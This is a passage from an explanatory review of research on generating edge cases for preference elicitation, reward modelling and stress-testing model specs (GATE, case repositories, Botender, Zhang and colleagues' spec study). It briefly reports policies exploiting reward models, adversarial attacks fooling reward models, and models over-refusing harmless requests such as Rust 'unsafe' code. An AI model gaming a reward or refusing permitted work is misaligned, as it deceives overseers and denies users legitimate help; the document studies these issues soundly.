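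The user's reason for choosing a segment changes the label. For example, a choice made because the other segment was unsafe might get a target probability of 1, and an ordinary choice 0.75. In the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of about 1.1 gives a probability of 0.75, but no finite gap gives 1, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. Users can therefore show that a mistake is dangerous as well as worse. In experiments with real users, DROPJ greatly reduced the computation needed for training and sometimes improved driving, though emphasising one aspect of safety could reduce performance or other aspects of safety.

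DROPJ's drives happen before the reward model exists, so the driver can't look for that model's mistakes. The drives cover only the hazards the driver thinks of, which is the same weakness Redwood's contractors had. ReQueST's high-reward search is slower but can find errors nobody anticipated.

Other methods also use an optimiser, but ask people for comparisons. *CRED*, by Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), learns how much weight a person gives to features such as path length or crossing grass. It samples several sets of weights, computes the best route under each, and looks for the pair whose comparison would give the most information about the true weights. It also changes the imagined surroundings, for instance by turning grass into gravel, to find settings where the sampled weights lead to different routes.

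The acquisition function in CRED is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights, which can also be written as

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible. If one gives a 95% chance that the person picks route A and the other gives 5%, the answer is worth 0.71 bits. If both give 50%, it is worth nothing. The overall prediction is 50% in both cases, but only the first question separates the two hypotheses. The function therefore favours model uncertainty over questions that the person would find a toss-up.

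Tung and colleagues compared CRED with two alternatives in a study with 25 people, who each answered six questions per task. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned and intended rewards, and all figures are medians.

| Source of the questions | Accuracy, tabletop task | Accuracy, navigation task | Ease of choosing (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random routes in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
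| Variations on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but the other differences in accuracy were. Random routes in random surroundings had been competitive with CRED in the simulated navigation task, yet people found them harder to interpret. Tests with simulated users can therefore miss the difficulty people have with unrealistic questions, which is a reason for caution about ReQueST's original results. Participants in this study were told what to prefer, such as keeping the robot's arm away from electronics, so it measured how well CRED recovers a stated preference rather than one that people are still working out.

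*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) describes a simpler approach, which is to choose a new starting state, run the current controller and an alternative from there, and ask which result is better. The alternative can be a controller from an earlier round, so the answer can also show whether the latest controller is an improvement.

Some recent methods synthesise cases without asking a person to judge them. *PRIMT* (2025) describes editing a key step of a preferred trajectory to make the result worse. A language model checks that the result is worse before the pair enters the training data. Since the two trajectories otherwise share the same structure, the reward model has a better chance of learning which step mattered.

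*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to text by training a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. These attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, which gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The procedure then pairs each successful attack with an ordinary response and records the attack as the rejected one, without asking a person to compare them. Reward models trained on these pairs supported about three times as many steps of reinforcement learning before the language model being trained began to exploit them.

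Automatic labels are reasonable for gibberish, which is clearly bad, but much riskier for responses near a boundary. Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement between reward models predicted a response's quality, as scored by a stronger reward model. The correlation was −0.70 for responses written to attack the reward model, but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. Two reward models may also disagree because the people who labelled their training data did. An automatic rejection would then record a preference that no person had expressed, in the kind of case where ReQueST would have asked the user.

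## Language models that write edge cases: GATE and case repositories

ReQueST needed a simulator to show people imagined situations. When a few sentences can describe a situation, a language model can write it directly, and the developer can guide the search with plain English instructions. Researchers have used model-written cases to learn what one person wants, to gather a community's judgements on variations of a case, and to show people where a rule they wrote is unclear.

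GATE (generative active task elicitation) is a method for questioning one person. Li, Tamkin and colleagues introduced it in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) and revised the paper for ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Both versions report the same experiment but highlight different kinds of question.

### How GATE questions one person

GATE is meant for preferences that people can apply but struggle to write down. One participant wrote that an email address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted an address ending in .edu. People also overestimate how fully they have described their preferences. Participants who described their taste in articles rated the coverage of their description at 5.3 out of 7, but the rating fell to 3.9 after they saw some articles.

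In GATE, a language model asks the person questions. A language model then reads the transcript and predicts how the person would judge new cases. Nobody retrains a model on the answers, because the transcript simply becomes part of the prompt. The goal is to minimise, on average over people,

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

where s is the specification, meaning everything the person has said, and C(s) is the effort it took, such as the number of words typed. The person's own judgements are f, the model's predictions are f̂(s), and A is the average gap between them. The constants α and β set how much effort a better prediction is worth.

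Suppose a written description takes 100 words and leaves the model wrong on 30 cases in 100, while answering questions takes 40 words and leaves it wrong on 35. The description is better only if β is more than 1,200 times α, which means that avoiding one mistake per 100 cases is worth typing more than 12 extra words.

Li and colleagues fixed the effort at five minutes and compared the predictions, without optimising the formula directly. CRED, the route-planning method, calculates how much each answer would reduce its uncertainty, but GATE only prompts GPT-4 to write "the most informative edge case" and to cover aspects that earlier cases missed. It doesn't check that the result is near a boundary. The sample edge case in the email instructions was username@example.com, which almost anyone would accept. The instruction to cover new aspects also spreads the questions across different aspects,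 whereas halving repeatedly tests the same threshold.

### Three kinds of question

Each participant answered one kind of question. Some judged concrete cases that GPT-4 had invented, some answered yes-or-no questions, and some answered open-ended ones. All could add explanations.

One topic was when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 invented a case of someone stealing from a large corporation to feed a family. The participant had no problem with that, but said it would be wrong to steal "to get back at the corporation". The concrete case drew out this distinction even though GPT-4 had not asked about revenge.

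One yes-or-no question was about someone who could afford the bread but found the store closed. The participant answered no, because "you are causing damage to the store". An open-ended question was about how hunger and poverty affect the ethics of the theft, and the reply was that stealing is wrong but taking bread to survive isn't immoral. The yes-or-no question is effectively another invented case, so the three formats overlapped more on this topic than their names suggest.

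The difference is clearer for email addresses. One participant rejected user.name+alias@example.co.uk, possibly because of the dot, the plus sign or the ending. The participant later accepted another address with a dot in the username, which left the plus sign and the ending as possible reasons. Another participant, asked a yes-or-no question about special characters, settled three features at once by replying that subdomains and underscores were fine but plus signs were not. An open-ended question about special characters got the reply "A dot separating name", which leaves it unclear whether anything else is allowed.

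A label on a concrete case therefore shows what a person would actually do, but often not why. A general question can get the reason directly if the person knows it. The participant who wanted only .com and .co.uk addresses didn't know it, and showing them a .edu address would have exposed the mistake.

### How well the answers predicted people's judgements

The experiment had 388 participants and three topics: which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, and which strings look like valid email addresses. Each combination of topic and method had 19 to 31 participants. GPT-4 wrote the questions and made the predictions. For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes describing their preferences in a paragraph. For articles only, two more groups labelled real examples, which were chosen at random for one group and to cover a range of subjects for the other.

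Afterwards, each participant judged a fixed set of test cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that the participant would say yes to each one. The score, p(correct), is the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer. An estimate of 0.8 scores 0.8 if the participant says yes and 0.2 if the participant says no.

Li and colleagues calculated how far this score had risen after each minute and took the area under the curve, so a method gets credit for learning quickly. If two methods both gain 0.10 in five minutes, the area is 0.45 for one that makes the whole gain in the first minute and 0.25 for one that climbs steadily.

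All three kinds of question improved predictions on all three topics compared with asking nothing. The gains were statistically significant for articles and bread, but for email addresses only the invented edge cases gave a significant gain. According to the preprint by Li and colleagues, GATE also beat the participants' own paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings by the final score and in 7 of 10 by the area under the curve.

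For email addresses, the paragraphs were easy to outperform because GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with them than with no information at all. Open-ended questions did outperform the paragraphs on this topic, as Li and colleagues report in the ICLR version, but they did not significantly outperform asking nothing.

For articles, open-ended questions significantly beat both paragraphs and labeled real examples. This is plausible because "I like science but not finance" covers thousands of articles, while a label on one article leaves it unclear whether the person liked the subject, the source or the style. For bread, none of the three formats was significantly better than a paragraph.

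The results suggest using invented cases when people can recognise a right answer more easily than they can state the rule, and plain questions when people have a broad preference they can describe. The support for this is modest because Li and colleagues compared each kind of question with the other methods rather than with the other kinds of question, and because topic and test material changed together.

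The 16 test articles came from popular newspapers and magazines, but Li and colleagues wrote the 28 bread scenarios and 54 email addresses themselves. They designed the addresses to test many technical requirements, such as foreign characters and length limits. The email test was therefore a collection of edge cases, which probably favoured a method that had asked about odd addresses. Most addresses that people type into a sign-up form are ordinary, so the experiment doesn't show which questions would prevent the most mistakes in practice.

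### What changed in the ICLR version

The preprint highlighted yes-or-no questions, which did better than paragraphs in every setting, though the difference was not significant for bread. The ICLR version drops that claim and the counts out of ten. It highlights open-ended questions instead, which matched paragraphs for bread and beat them on the other two topics.

That choice depends partly on the score. Suppose a transcript justifies 70% confidence that the person will say yes. Predicting 0.7 scores 0.58 on average, but predicting 1 scores 0.70, so questions that only make GPT-4's predictions more confident can raise p(correct). When Li and colleagues used a measure based only on how the model ranks the test cases, the gains were smaller, especially for open-ended questions. Differences between methods were also less often significant at the end of the five minutes, which suggests that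 GATE's advantage was largely speed.

The ICLR version adds tests with other models. When GPT-4o made the predictions from the same transcripts, open-ended questions still did best for articles but fell behind for email addresses. GPT-4o took careless answers more literally. One participant said an address didn't need a dot after the @ sign and then accepted user@domain.edu. GPT-4 predicted that acceptance, but GPT-4o didn't. Mixtral, an open model, was about as good as GPT-4 at asking questions overall, but it could get stuck on one topic. It asked one participant about post-apocalyptic fiction for more than ten turns, until the participant asked to talk about something else. When the participant switched to running, Mixtral returned to a similar theme by asking how running might help in an emergency.

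Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed people's views. Participants who had answered its questions accepted the test cases at about the same rates as those who had written paragraphs. This makes a large shift in one direction unlikely, but opposite changes in different people could have cancelled out.

Replacing the participants with GPT-4 worked less well. Li and colleagues gave it short descriptions of imaginary people and had it answer as them. The methods that did well with these simulated participants also tended to do well with real ones for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral question about bread. Simulated participants were therefore least useful for the question that developers have most reason to ask real people.

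### From one person to a community

A GATE transcript describes one person, but many AI systems serve people who disagree. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a process modelled on case law. A community judges specific cases, and an AI system later uses those judgements as precedents. They started with legal advice.

The first step was to collect 33 seed cases, which are questions that someone might put to a chatbot. Many came from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users asks what legal strategy to adopt. The games are free, and the company sells user data and shows adverts.

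In the second step, Feng and colleagues held six online workshops with 20 legal experts to find out which facts matter. The experts considered five styles of reply: a content warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer citing the law, and a follow-up question. They discussed which replies they would be comfortable with a member of the public receiving, and what their choice depended on. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operated, whether its advertising providers also collected data, whether minors played, what kind of data was involved, and how the terms of service were worded. Feng and colleagues call these facts dimensions.

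In the third step, the user chooses a dimension and a number of versions, and GPT-4 rewrites a seed case along that dimension. When asked for three versions that varied the providers' data collection, GPT-4 wrote one in which the providers collect nothing, one in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share the data with the company.

This gives more control than GATE's invented cases, because if people judge two versions differently, the fact that was deliberately changed is the likely reason. But GPT-4 changed other details too. In the original case, the owner asked an open question about legal strategy, while in all three versions the question is specifically about privacy law, advertising rules and user consent. In one version, the company also clearly communicates its data sales in the terms of service, which is relevant to another of the experts' dimensions.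 A rater who prefers a more specific answer for one of these versions may be responding to the more specific question rather than to the changed fact.

### Varying two facts at once

Feng and colleagues show variations along a single dimension. The grid below adds a second, the players' ages, with verdicts invented for illustration. "Answer" means raters accept a specific answer citing the law, and "refer" means they want the chatbot to send the owner to a lawyer.

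| Advertising providers | Adults only | Some teenagers | Mostly children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect no data | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Collect data and keep it | Answer | Answer | Refer |
| Collect data and share it | Answer | Refer | Refer |

If the developer starts at the top left and changes one fact at a time, they see only the top row and the left column, where the verdict is always "answer". They could conclude that neither fact matters. The boundary appears only when both facts change, for example when teenagers play and the providers also share data.

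When the verdict changes between neighbouring cells, the developer can ask for cases in between, such as a game in which a tenth or a third of the players are children. This resembles the halving search on the message board, but it works only for dimensions with a natural order, such as players' ages, and not for kinds of data, such as locations, photographs and payment details.

The number of cases also grows quickly. If each of the 33 seeds had five dimensions with three versions of each, changing one dimension at a time would produce 495 cases, and using every combination would produce 8,019. In the proposed judging task, a rater scores five replies on three scales, so one person would give 15 ratings per case, or about 120,000 to cover every combination. The case-generation method doesn't select which combinations to show, so a developer would have to choose them.

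### What was built and what was proposed

In the fourth step, paid members of the public rate how appropriate each reply is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit muddled cases written by GPT-4. Feng and colleagues describe this workflow but report no ratings from it, and they were still looking for a way to tell when a case had enough judgements.

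They had therefore built the first three steps, at least for legal advice. They had also proposed using the judged cases to guide a model, but Caputo (2026) says in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that nobody had yet used the approach to train or align a language model. Caputo wrote most of the essay in 2024 and has since begun working with the team, so this statement describes the project's early stage.

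Feng and colleagues also suggest that a case may be a weak precedent if it is ambiguous or if people have no firm opinion about it, which is odd for a method that generates variations around difficult questions. The suggestion makes sense if the repository is meant to tell a model what to do. But a repository of only firm verdicts would hide disagreement, like the filtered datasets that Bao and colleagues criticise, and a model could extend a nearby verdict to the missing cases. Keeping those cases with a label such as "no settled view" would avoid this.

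Caputo wants to use cases to give meaning to written principles. If a developer tells a model to be "just", the model fills in the meaning of the word from its training data, and the developer can't easily predict the result. In Caputo's proposal, people first choose or write principles. A language model then generates sample cases, and people pick the outcomes that match what they meant. If people who started from different principles choose the same outcome, the community can use it without first agreeing on a theory. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement.

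Caputo would also drop the experts' dimensions. Once people have settled a case, the language model would produce others that resemble it in various ways, and the relevant similarities would emerge from people's decisions. This avoids giving lawyers control over what counts as relevant, but it gives much of that control to the language model, because people can't show that the players' ages matter if the model never varies them. Caputo presents these ideas as proposals that need to be tested in experiments. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether difficult cases are a good basis for general rules.

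*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) drew its scenarios from existing collections of realistic mental health and legal cases instead of using model-written variations. Twenty-two experts, in eight small groups, drafted rules for a chatbot while testing how it behaved under each draft. Rules written with PolicyPad overlapped less with published documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec than rules written with a baseline tool. Many of the new rules concerned when to defer to a human expert and which facts to ask for early in a conversation. Novel rules aren't necessarily better, but the result shows that experts can find gaps without model-written cases.

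### Cases written to test a rule's wording

In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2025) tested model-written cases on people who were writing rules for themselves. The Botender system lets members of a Discord server, an online chat community, design a shared bot. For each of the bot's tasks, members describe in ordinary language when it should act (the trigger) and what it should do (the action).

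Botender starts from the wording of the rule, whereas case repositories start from a situation and another approach starts from two conflicting values. Botender looks for three common problems: ambiguous phrases, wording that is too narrow, and unintended effects on the community. For each problem, one language model component finds a suspect phrase and another writes a message to expose the problem. The bot replies to the message, and a third component checks whether the reply demonstrates the problem. A final component selects five of the cases that pass this check to show to members.

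Suppose the neighbourhood message board used Botender to enforce "no advertising". The first component might flag "advertising" as ambiguous, and the second might write the post about a daughter who has started babysitting. The bot might tell the mother to post her advert elsewhere. Residents would see the post and the reply together, and could vote on whether the reply was good, discuss it and edit the rule.

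Botender reruns all the saved cases after every edit. If a resident adds an exception for family news, the others can check whether a plumber's advert now gets through. This helps residents catch edits that fix a boundary case but break an ordinary one, but only if somebody has saved the ordinary case.

Kuo and colleagues compared these cases with standard test cases, which a language model wrote to be relevant to the rule but not to expose its weaknesses. Ninety people each reviewed one of nine bot instructions with five cases of each kind, without knowing which method had produced them. They agreed more strongly that Botender's cases revealed ways to improve the instructions (an average rating of 4.1 against 3.5) and that people might disagree about the bot's reply (3.9 against 3.2). Both differences were statistically significant. Most participants also said that Botender's set revealed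 more problems, and one called the standard cases "more cut and dry".

These ratings measure what people expected the cases to achieve. Participants didn't rewrite the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that Botender's cases lead to better instructions. Participants also guessed whether others would disagree. Ten people saw each case, so Kuo and colleagues could have measured disagreement directly by having them vote on the bot's reply and counting the votes.

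In a field study closer to actual use, 31 members of six Discord communities used Botender for five days, saved 800 test cases and deployed 69 tasks. According to the reasons they gave for each edit, they were more likely to revise a task in response to Botender's generated cases. They also agreed that the finished bot suited their community, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 7.

The study had no comparison group, however, and its rules encouraged both editing and attention to the cases. Participants had to create or edit a proposal every day, and they had to vote on at least one case before they could save an edit. The stakes were also mostly low. For example, one group's bot posted a picture of a suspicious sideways glance whenever someone said anything "questionable or suspicious", and misjudging a boundary case there wouldn't do much harm.

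The bot and every component that wrote or filtered cases used GPT-4.1. If the model interprets a phrase in only one way, it may not flag the phrase as ambiguous, even if community members interpret it differently. Members could catch such a phrase by entering a case by hand, but someone had to think of the case first.

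## Using disagreement among models to find gaps in a model spec

Comparing several models can expose ambiguities that Botender's single model might miss. If the models respond very differently to the same request, the rules they were trained to follow may allow more than one reading.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used this idea to look for faults in a model spec, a developer's published document on how its models should behave. Three of the five authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, but they tested OpenAI's spec because they considered it the only detailed public one.

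The idea comes from query by committee, an active learning method from 1992 that selects examples on which a group of models disagrees. ReQueST's ensemble works similarly, but its members all learned from one user's labels. The twelve commercial models in the stress test differ in size, age and training data, so their disagreement has many more possible causes.

### Turning pairs of values into questions

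OpenAI already had prompts that test how well models follow each principle in its spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models helped write these prompts and experts reviewed them. Like Sparrow's rule-by-rule attacks, prompts that test one principle at a time can miss conflicts between principles, so Zhang and colleagues built their questions around pairs of values.

They started from 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in Claude's real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". From the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs, they drew 150,000 at random. For each pair, a language model wrote a question a user might ask that forces the response to trade off one value against the other.

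Some of these questions were too easy to avoid answering. One asked for the model's favourite piece of music, which a model can decline to name without frustrating anybody. The language model therefore rewrote every question twice, each time making the user strongly favour one of the two values. In one question, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%.

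Three versions of each of 150,000 questions would make 450,000, and a little over 410,000 remained. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset has too few questions about genuine biological and chemical risks, because the models writing the questions often refused sensitive topics. A developer would need another source of questions for those parts of a spec.

### How the disagreement score works

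Five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 answered the questions. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a language model directly for a numerical score often gave inconsistent results, so they split the scoring into two steps. For each question and each value, Claude 4 Opus described seven ways of responding, scored from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favour of it). A language model then matched each response to the closest description. The prompt for this step included the name of the model that wrote each response, which could have influenced the scores.

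The disagreement on a question x among a set of models M is the larger of two standard deviations:

D(x, M) = max( SD of the scores on value 1, SD of the scores on value 2 )

Suppose an internet provider asks whether to charge less in poor rural areas than in rich cities, and five models receive these invented scores:

| Value | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social equity | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.79 |
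| Business effectiveness | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.89 |

For social equity, the squared distances from the mean add up to 16. Dividing by five gives 3.2, and the square root is 1.79. D is therefore 1.79, which is above the threshold of 1.5, so the question counts as high-disagreement. Averaging the two standard deviations would have given 1.34, and the question would have been excluded.

A score of 1.5 or more guarantees that at least two models are 3 or more points apart. An even split reaches this threshold more easily than a lone dissenter does. If twelve models split evenly into two camps, a gap of 3 points is enough. If eleven agree and one differs, a gap of 5 points gives only 1.38, so the dissenter has to be at the opposite end of the scale from the rest. Zhang and colleagues therefore searched for lone dissenters separately, by looking for responses at least 4 points away from those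 of nine or more other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most such responses, Grok often by complying with requests that other models refused and Claude often by refusing harmless ones.

### Removing duplicates but keeping odd questions

To remove the many near-duplicates from a dataset of 410,000 generated questions, Zhang and colleagues converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places questions with similar meanings close together. The basic procedure picks one question at random, then repeatedly adds the question farthest from all those already chosen. It stops when every remaining question is within a distance of 0.4 of one already chosen. About 300,000 questions remained. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of them, and most of the models differed from one another on more than 70,000.

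To choose the final high-disagreement sets, Zhang and colleagues weighted the distances by the disagreement score and stopped at a weighted distance of 0.8. In the standard form of this algorithm, a question with a disagreement score of 2 is added if it is at least 0.4 from the nearest question already on the list, while one with a score of 1.6 must be at least 0.5 away. Among similar questions, the one that divides the models most is therefore likely to be kept.

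The procedure picks a question unlike any other early, because it is far from everything on the list. Methods that look for typical examples would tend to leave it out. Picking unusual questions helps to find rare gaps, but nobody can use the final list to estimate how common a problem is, because a thousand similar questions about working hours might shrink to a handful while one very strange question stays on the list.

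### Checking the responses against OpenAI's spec

The weighted selection left 26,295 questions that divided the five OpenAI models. To find out whether the spec was at fault, Zhang and colleagues gave three LLM judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the whole spec, with one question and one response at a time. Each judge called the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A response failed if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

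The most interesting questions were those on which all five OpenAI models failed, because if five responses take very different approaches and all fail, the spec may not allow any good response. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions from each source.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random questions | Questions dividing all 12 models | Questions dividing the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
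| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Among the questions that divided the OpenAI models, the share on which all five failed rose from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest. The lowest rate is no higher than the rate for random questions, so most of the benefit comes from the questions with the most disagreement. To collect 50 questions on which every model fails, a developer would have to check about 4,500 random questions, or about 515 of the most divisive ones. Finding the divisive questions took nearly 5 million responses, from 12 models answering 410,000 questions, so the reduction in checking matters most if people do it.

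The rise from 1.1% to 5.1% is weaker evidence of faults in the spec than it looks, because failures of every kind were more common on divisive questions. Among questions that at least one OpenAI model failed, all five failed 4.6% of the random ones and 6.2% of the divisive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Disagreement is clearly good at finding questions on which some model breaks the spec. It is much less certain that it also singles out questions with no compliant response, since at least one OpenAI model passed on about 95% of the divisive questions.

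All five models were judged to comply with the spec on 17.9% of the divisive questions, even though their responses differed widely. For example, when one user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the spec isn't detailed enough to distinguish good responses from poor ones. A developer might also leave some choices open on purpose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec does not aim to capture every detail.

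### How often the judges agreed

The judges themselves often disagreed. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two judges gave the same verdict 72% of the time on average, but judges flagging responses at random at these rates would have agreed 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the judges covered:

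κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

Researchers usually call this moderate agreement. It makes the results sensitive to the voting rule. If a single judge is enough to fail a response, all five models fail on 49.4% of the most divisive questions, up from 9.7%.

Some disagreements among the judges reveal gaps in the spec. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 accepted the response because everything in it was true. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate. Under the spec, responses should be factually accurate, but the judges could not tell from it whether a deliberate omission counts as inaccurate. Adding a sentence to the spec could settle this.

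### A contradiction and an ambiguity

Zhang and colleagues often found tension between the principle "assume best intentions" and the spec's safety restrictions. Suppose a user asks for information that would help a researcher but could also help somebody cause harm, and the spec's section on restricted content does not list that risk. Answering may break the safety rules, but refusing fails to assume good intentions. The spec normally resolves conflicts by ranking instructions by authority, but Zhang and colleagues place both principles at the same level, so the ranking doesn't help.

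They call this a logical inconsistency, but it may be closer to a missing threshold. A rule about how likely or how serious the harm must be would settle many of these requests. Boundary cases would remain near the threshold, but the models would at least have the same one.

The pricing question shows an ambiguity in the spec. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one OpenAI model emphasised social equity and another favoured letting the market decide. Both made reasonable arguments, but the judges found that both responses broke the principles "assume an objective point of view" and "don't have an agenda". Zhang and colleagues note that a truly neutral position may not exist here. Even a balanced list of advantages and disadvantages requires deciding which effects to include.

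### Other reasons why models disagree

Many disagreements have little to do with unclear rules. When an undecided voter asked for one-sided advice on whom to support, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. Zhang and colleagues would expect every developer's spec to require political neutrality, so these responses look like model failures. In another case, a user asked for code with "unsafe" types in Rust, a normal feature of the programming language. Larger models refused and smaller ones complied, probably because safety training had made the larger models too cautious.

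The number of disagreements also varied between models that share a spec. o3 and o4-mini diverged on 21,953 questions, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini diverged on 10,160. OpenAI trained all four to follow its spec, so the spec's wording alone cannot explain why one pair diverged more than twice as often. OpenAI says its models can depart from the spec because training lags behind a revision, accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour, or generalises in ways that nobody intended.

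In a blog post about the study, Zhang and colleagues accept that they cannot conclude that gaps in the spec are the only cause of the disagreement. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that a spec's content can influence behaviour. They trained models on documents discussing a spec before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed. This result makes it plausible that an unclear spec would produce inconsistent models, but does not show it, and gives little indication of how much of the disagreement in the stress test came from gaps in the spec.

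Evidence in the other direction is more informal. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* reports that ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to prompts tried for a lecture were more similar than different, despite large differences between the two companies' public documents. If models can behave similarly under different documents and differently under the same one, a developer can't infer much about the text from behaviour alone.

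The way researchers ask a question can also create apparent differences in values. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models choose between values in the abstract and allowed them to answer "depends" or "equal preference". Models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, which a forced choice would have hidden. The stress test allowed free responses, but many of its questions came from users who demanded one side of an argument. Some of the measured differences may therefore reflect how readily each model gives in to pressure.

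The compliance checks do not remove these doubts, because the judges are also language models and may misread the spec. One of them, o3, was also one of the models under test. Zhang and colleagues report verifying that most disagreements among the judges came from different interpretations rather than oversights. The study did not use an independent panel of people who know the spec, which would have been a stronger check. It also did not run the more direct test of rewriting an unclear passage, training models on the new version and seeing whether their responses converge.

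Models can also agree and be wrong. Every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, so the disagreement filter would have missed this request. The judges failed all the responses because the spec tells models to present views from any part of a spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues compare the request to an example in the spec, in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. The comparison is debatable, since a business plan doesn't require false claims about health, while an essay against vaccines probably would, so the models may have been right to refuse. Measuring disagreement can't settle this, so a developer also needs to check some of the questions on which every model agrees.

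### What people would still have to decide

No rater or member of the public judged any of the questions. Stress testing therefore finds questions worth asking, but the developer still has to answer them. Zhang and colleagues list human feedback as future work.

A developer could use the models' existing responses as preference pairs, for example by asking raters which of the two responses to the pricing question is better. If 60% chose the response about social equity, the developer would learn which response was more popular, but not whether either was objective. Asking "Does this response take a side?" would test the wording of the rule more directly. For requests that might be dangerous, raters could see versions of the same request with different levels of possible harm and say at which level they would stop helping.

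The rewritten versions of each question could also help find gaps in the spec. If raters want a cautious response to the neutral version and a compliant one when the user insists, the spec needs a rule for how much insistence should count. If raters want the same response to both, the models' responses shouldn't change either. The rewriting can also change other details, as GPT-4's variations did in the case repositories, so someone would have to check that the versions still describe the same situation.

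A developer would also have to decide which questions are worth the raters' time. Random pairs of values can produce situations that almost never arise, and the original list is weighted toward values that Claude tends to express. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for broad categories of user query that make models violate a spec, because real users are more likely to send queries of those kinds. The method looks for failures to follow the spec, so it complements a search for faults in the spec itself.

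### Public specs and their revisions

As of 2026, the main developers with public specs are OpenAI and Anthropic, which calls its spec Claude's Constitution. Lawfare counts only their two documents as stand-alone specifications of values used in training. It excludes Meta's acceptable-use policy, Google's guidelines for its app and xAI's published system prompts because they serve other purposes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (November 2025) also listed no detailed specification for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Outsiders can compare responses from those companies' models but have no equivalent document to check the responses against.

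OpenAI has revised its spec at least five times since the April 2025 version that Zhang and colleagues tested. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) link the September 2025 revision to AI agents and public input, including *Collective alignment* (2025), an OpenAI survey of more than 1,000 people. The next two revisions mainly concerned mental health and teenagers. The August 2026 revision also covered teenagers and clarified how models should handle false premises. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes this as an effort to help models apply human values in unfamiliar situations.

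None of these explanations mentions the stress test, so there is no public evidence that it led to a revision. OpenAI may still use similar methods internally. One of the usual reasons it gives for an update is finding ambiguities during development, where reasonable readings lead to different behaviour. The September 2025 revision changed how models should refuse, to make responses near safety boundaries more helpful. That addresses the problem in the self-defence example, but OpenAI made the change a month before the study came out.

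Questions that divide models could also improve the examples in a spec. OpenAI says its examples often use a hard prompt near an important decision boundary. But the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. The stress-test dataset contains thousands of harder prompts. To turn one into an example, OpenAI would have to settle the question that divided the models and write the correct response.

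## Asking the public about contested prompts: Collective Alignment and CoVal

Two months before the stress test came out, OpenAI published a study from a research programme it calls collective alignment. About 1,000 members of the public ranked responses to contested prompts, on which reasonable people might want different things, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec. In January 2026 it released CoVal, a dataset from the same study that records the reasons behind people's preferences. Both projects deliberately collected judgements on boundary cases, so OpenAI had to decide how to handle split votes.

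### Choosing the prompts and the responses

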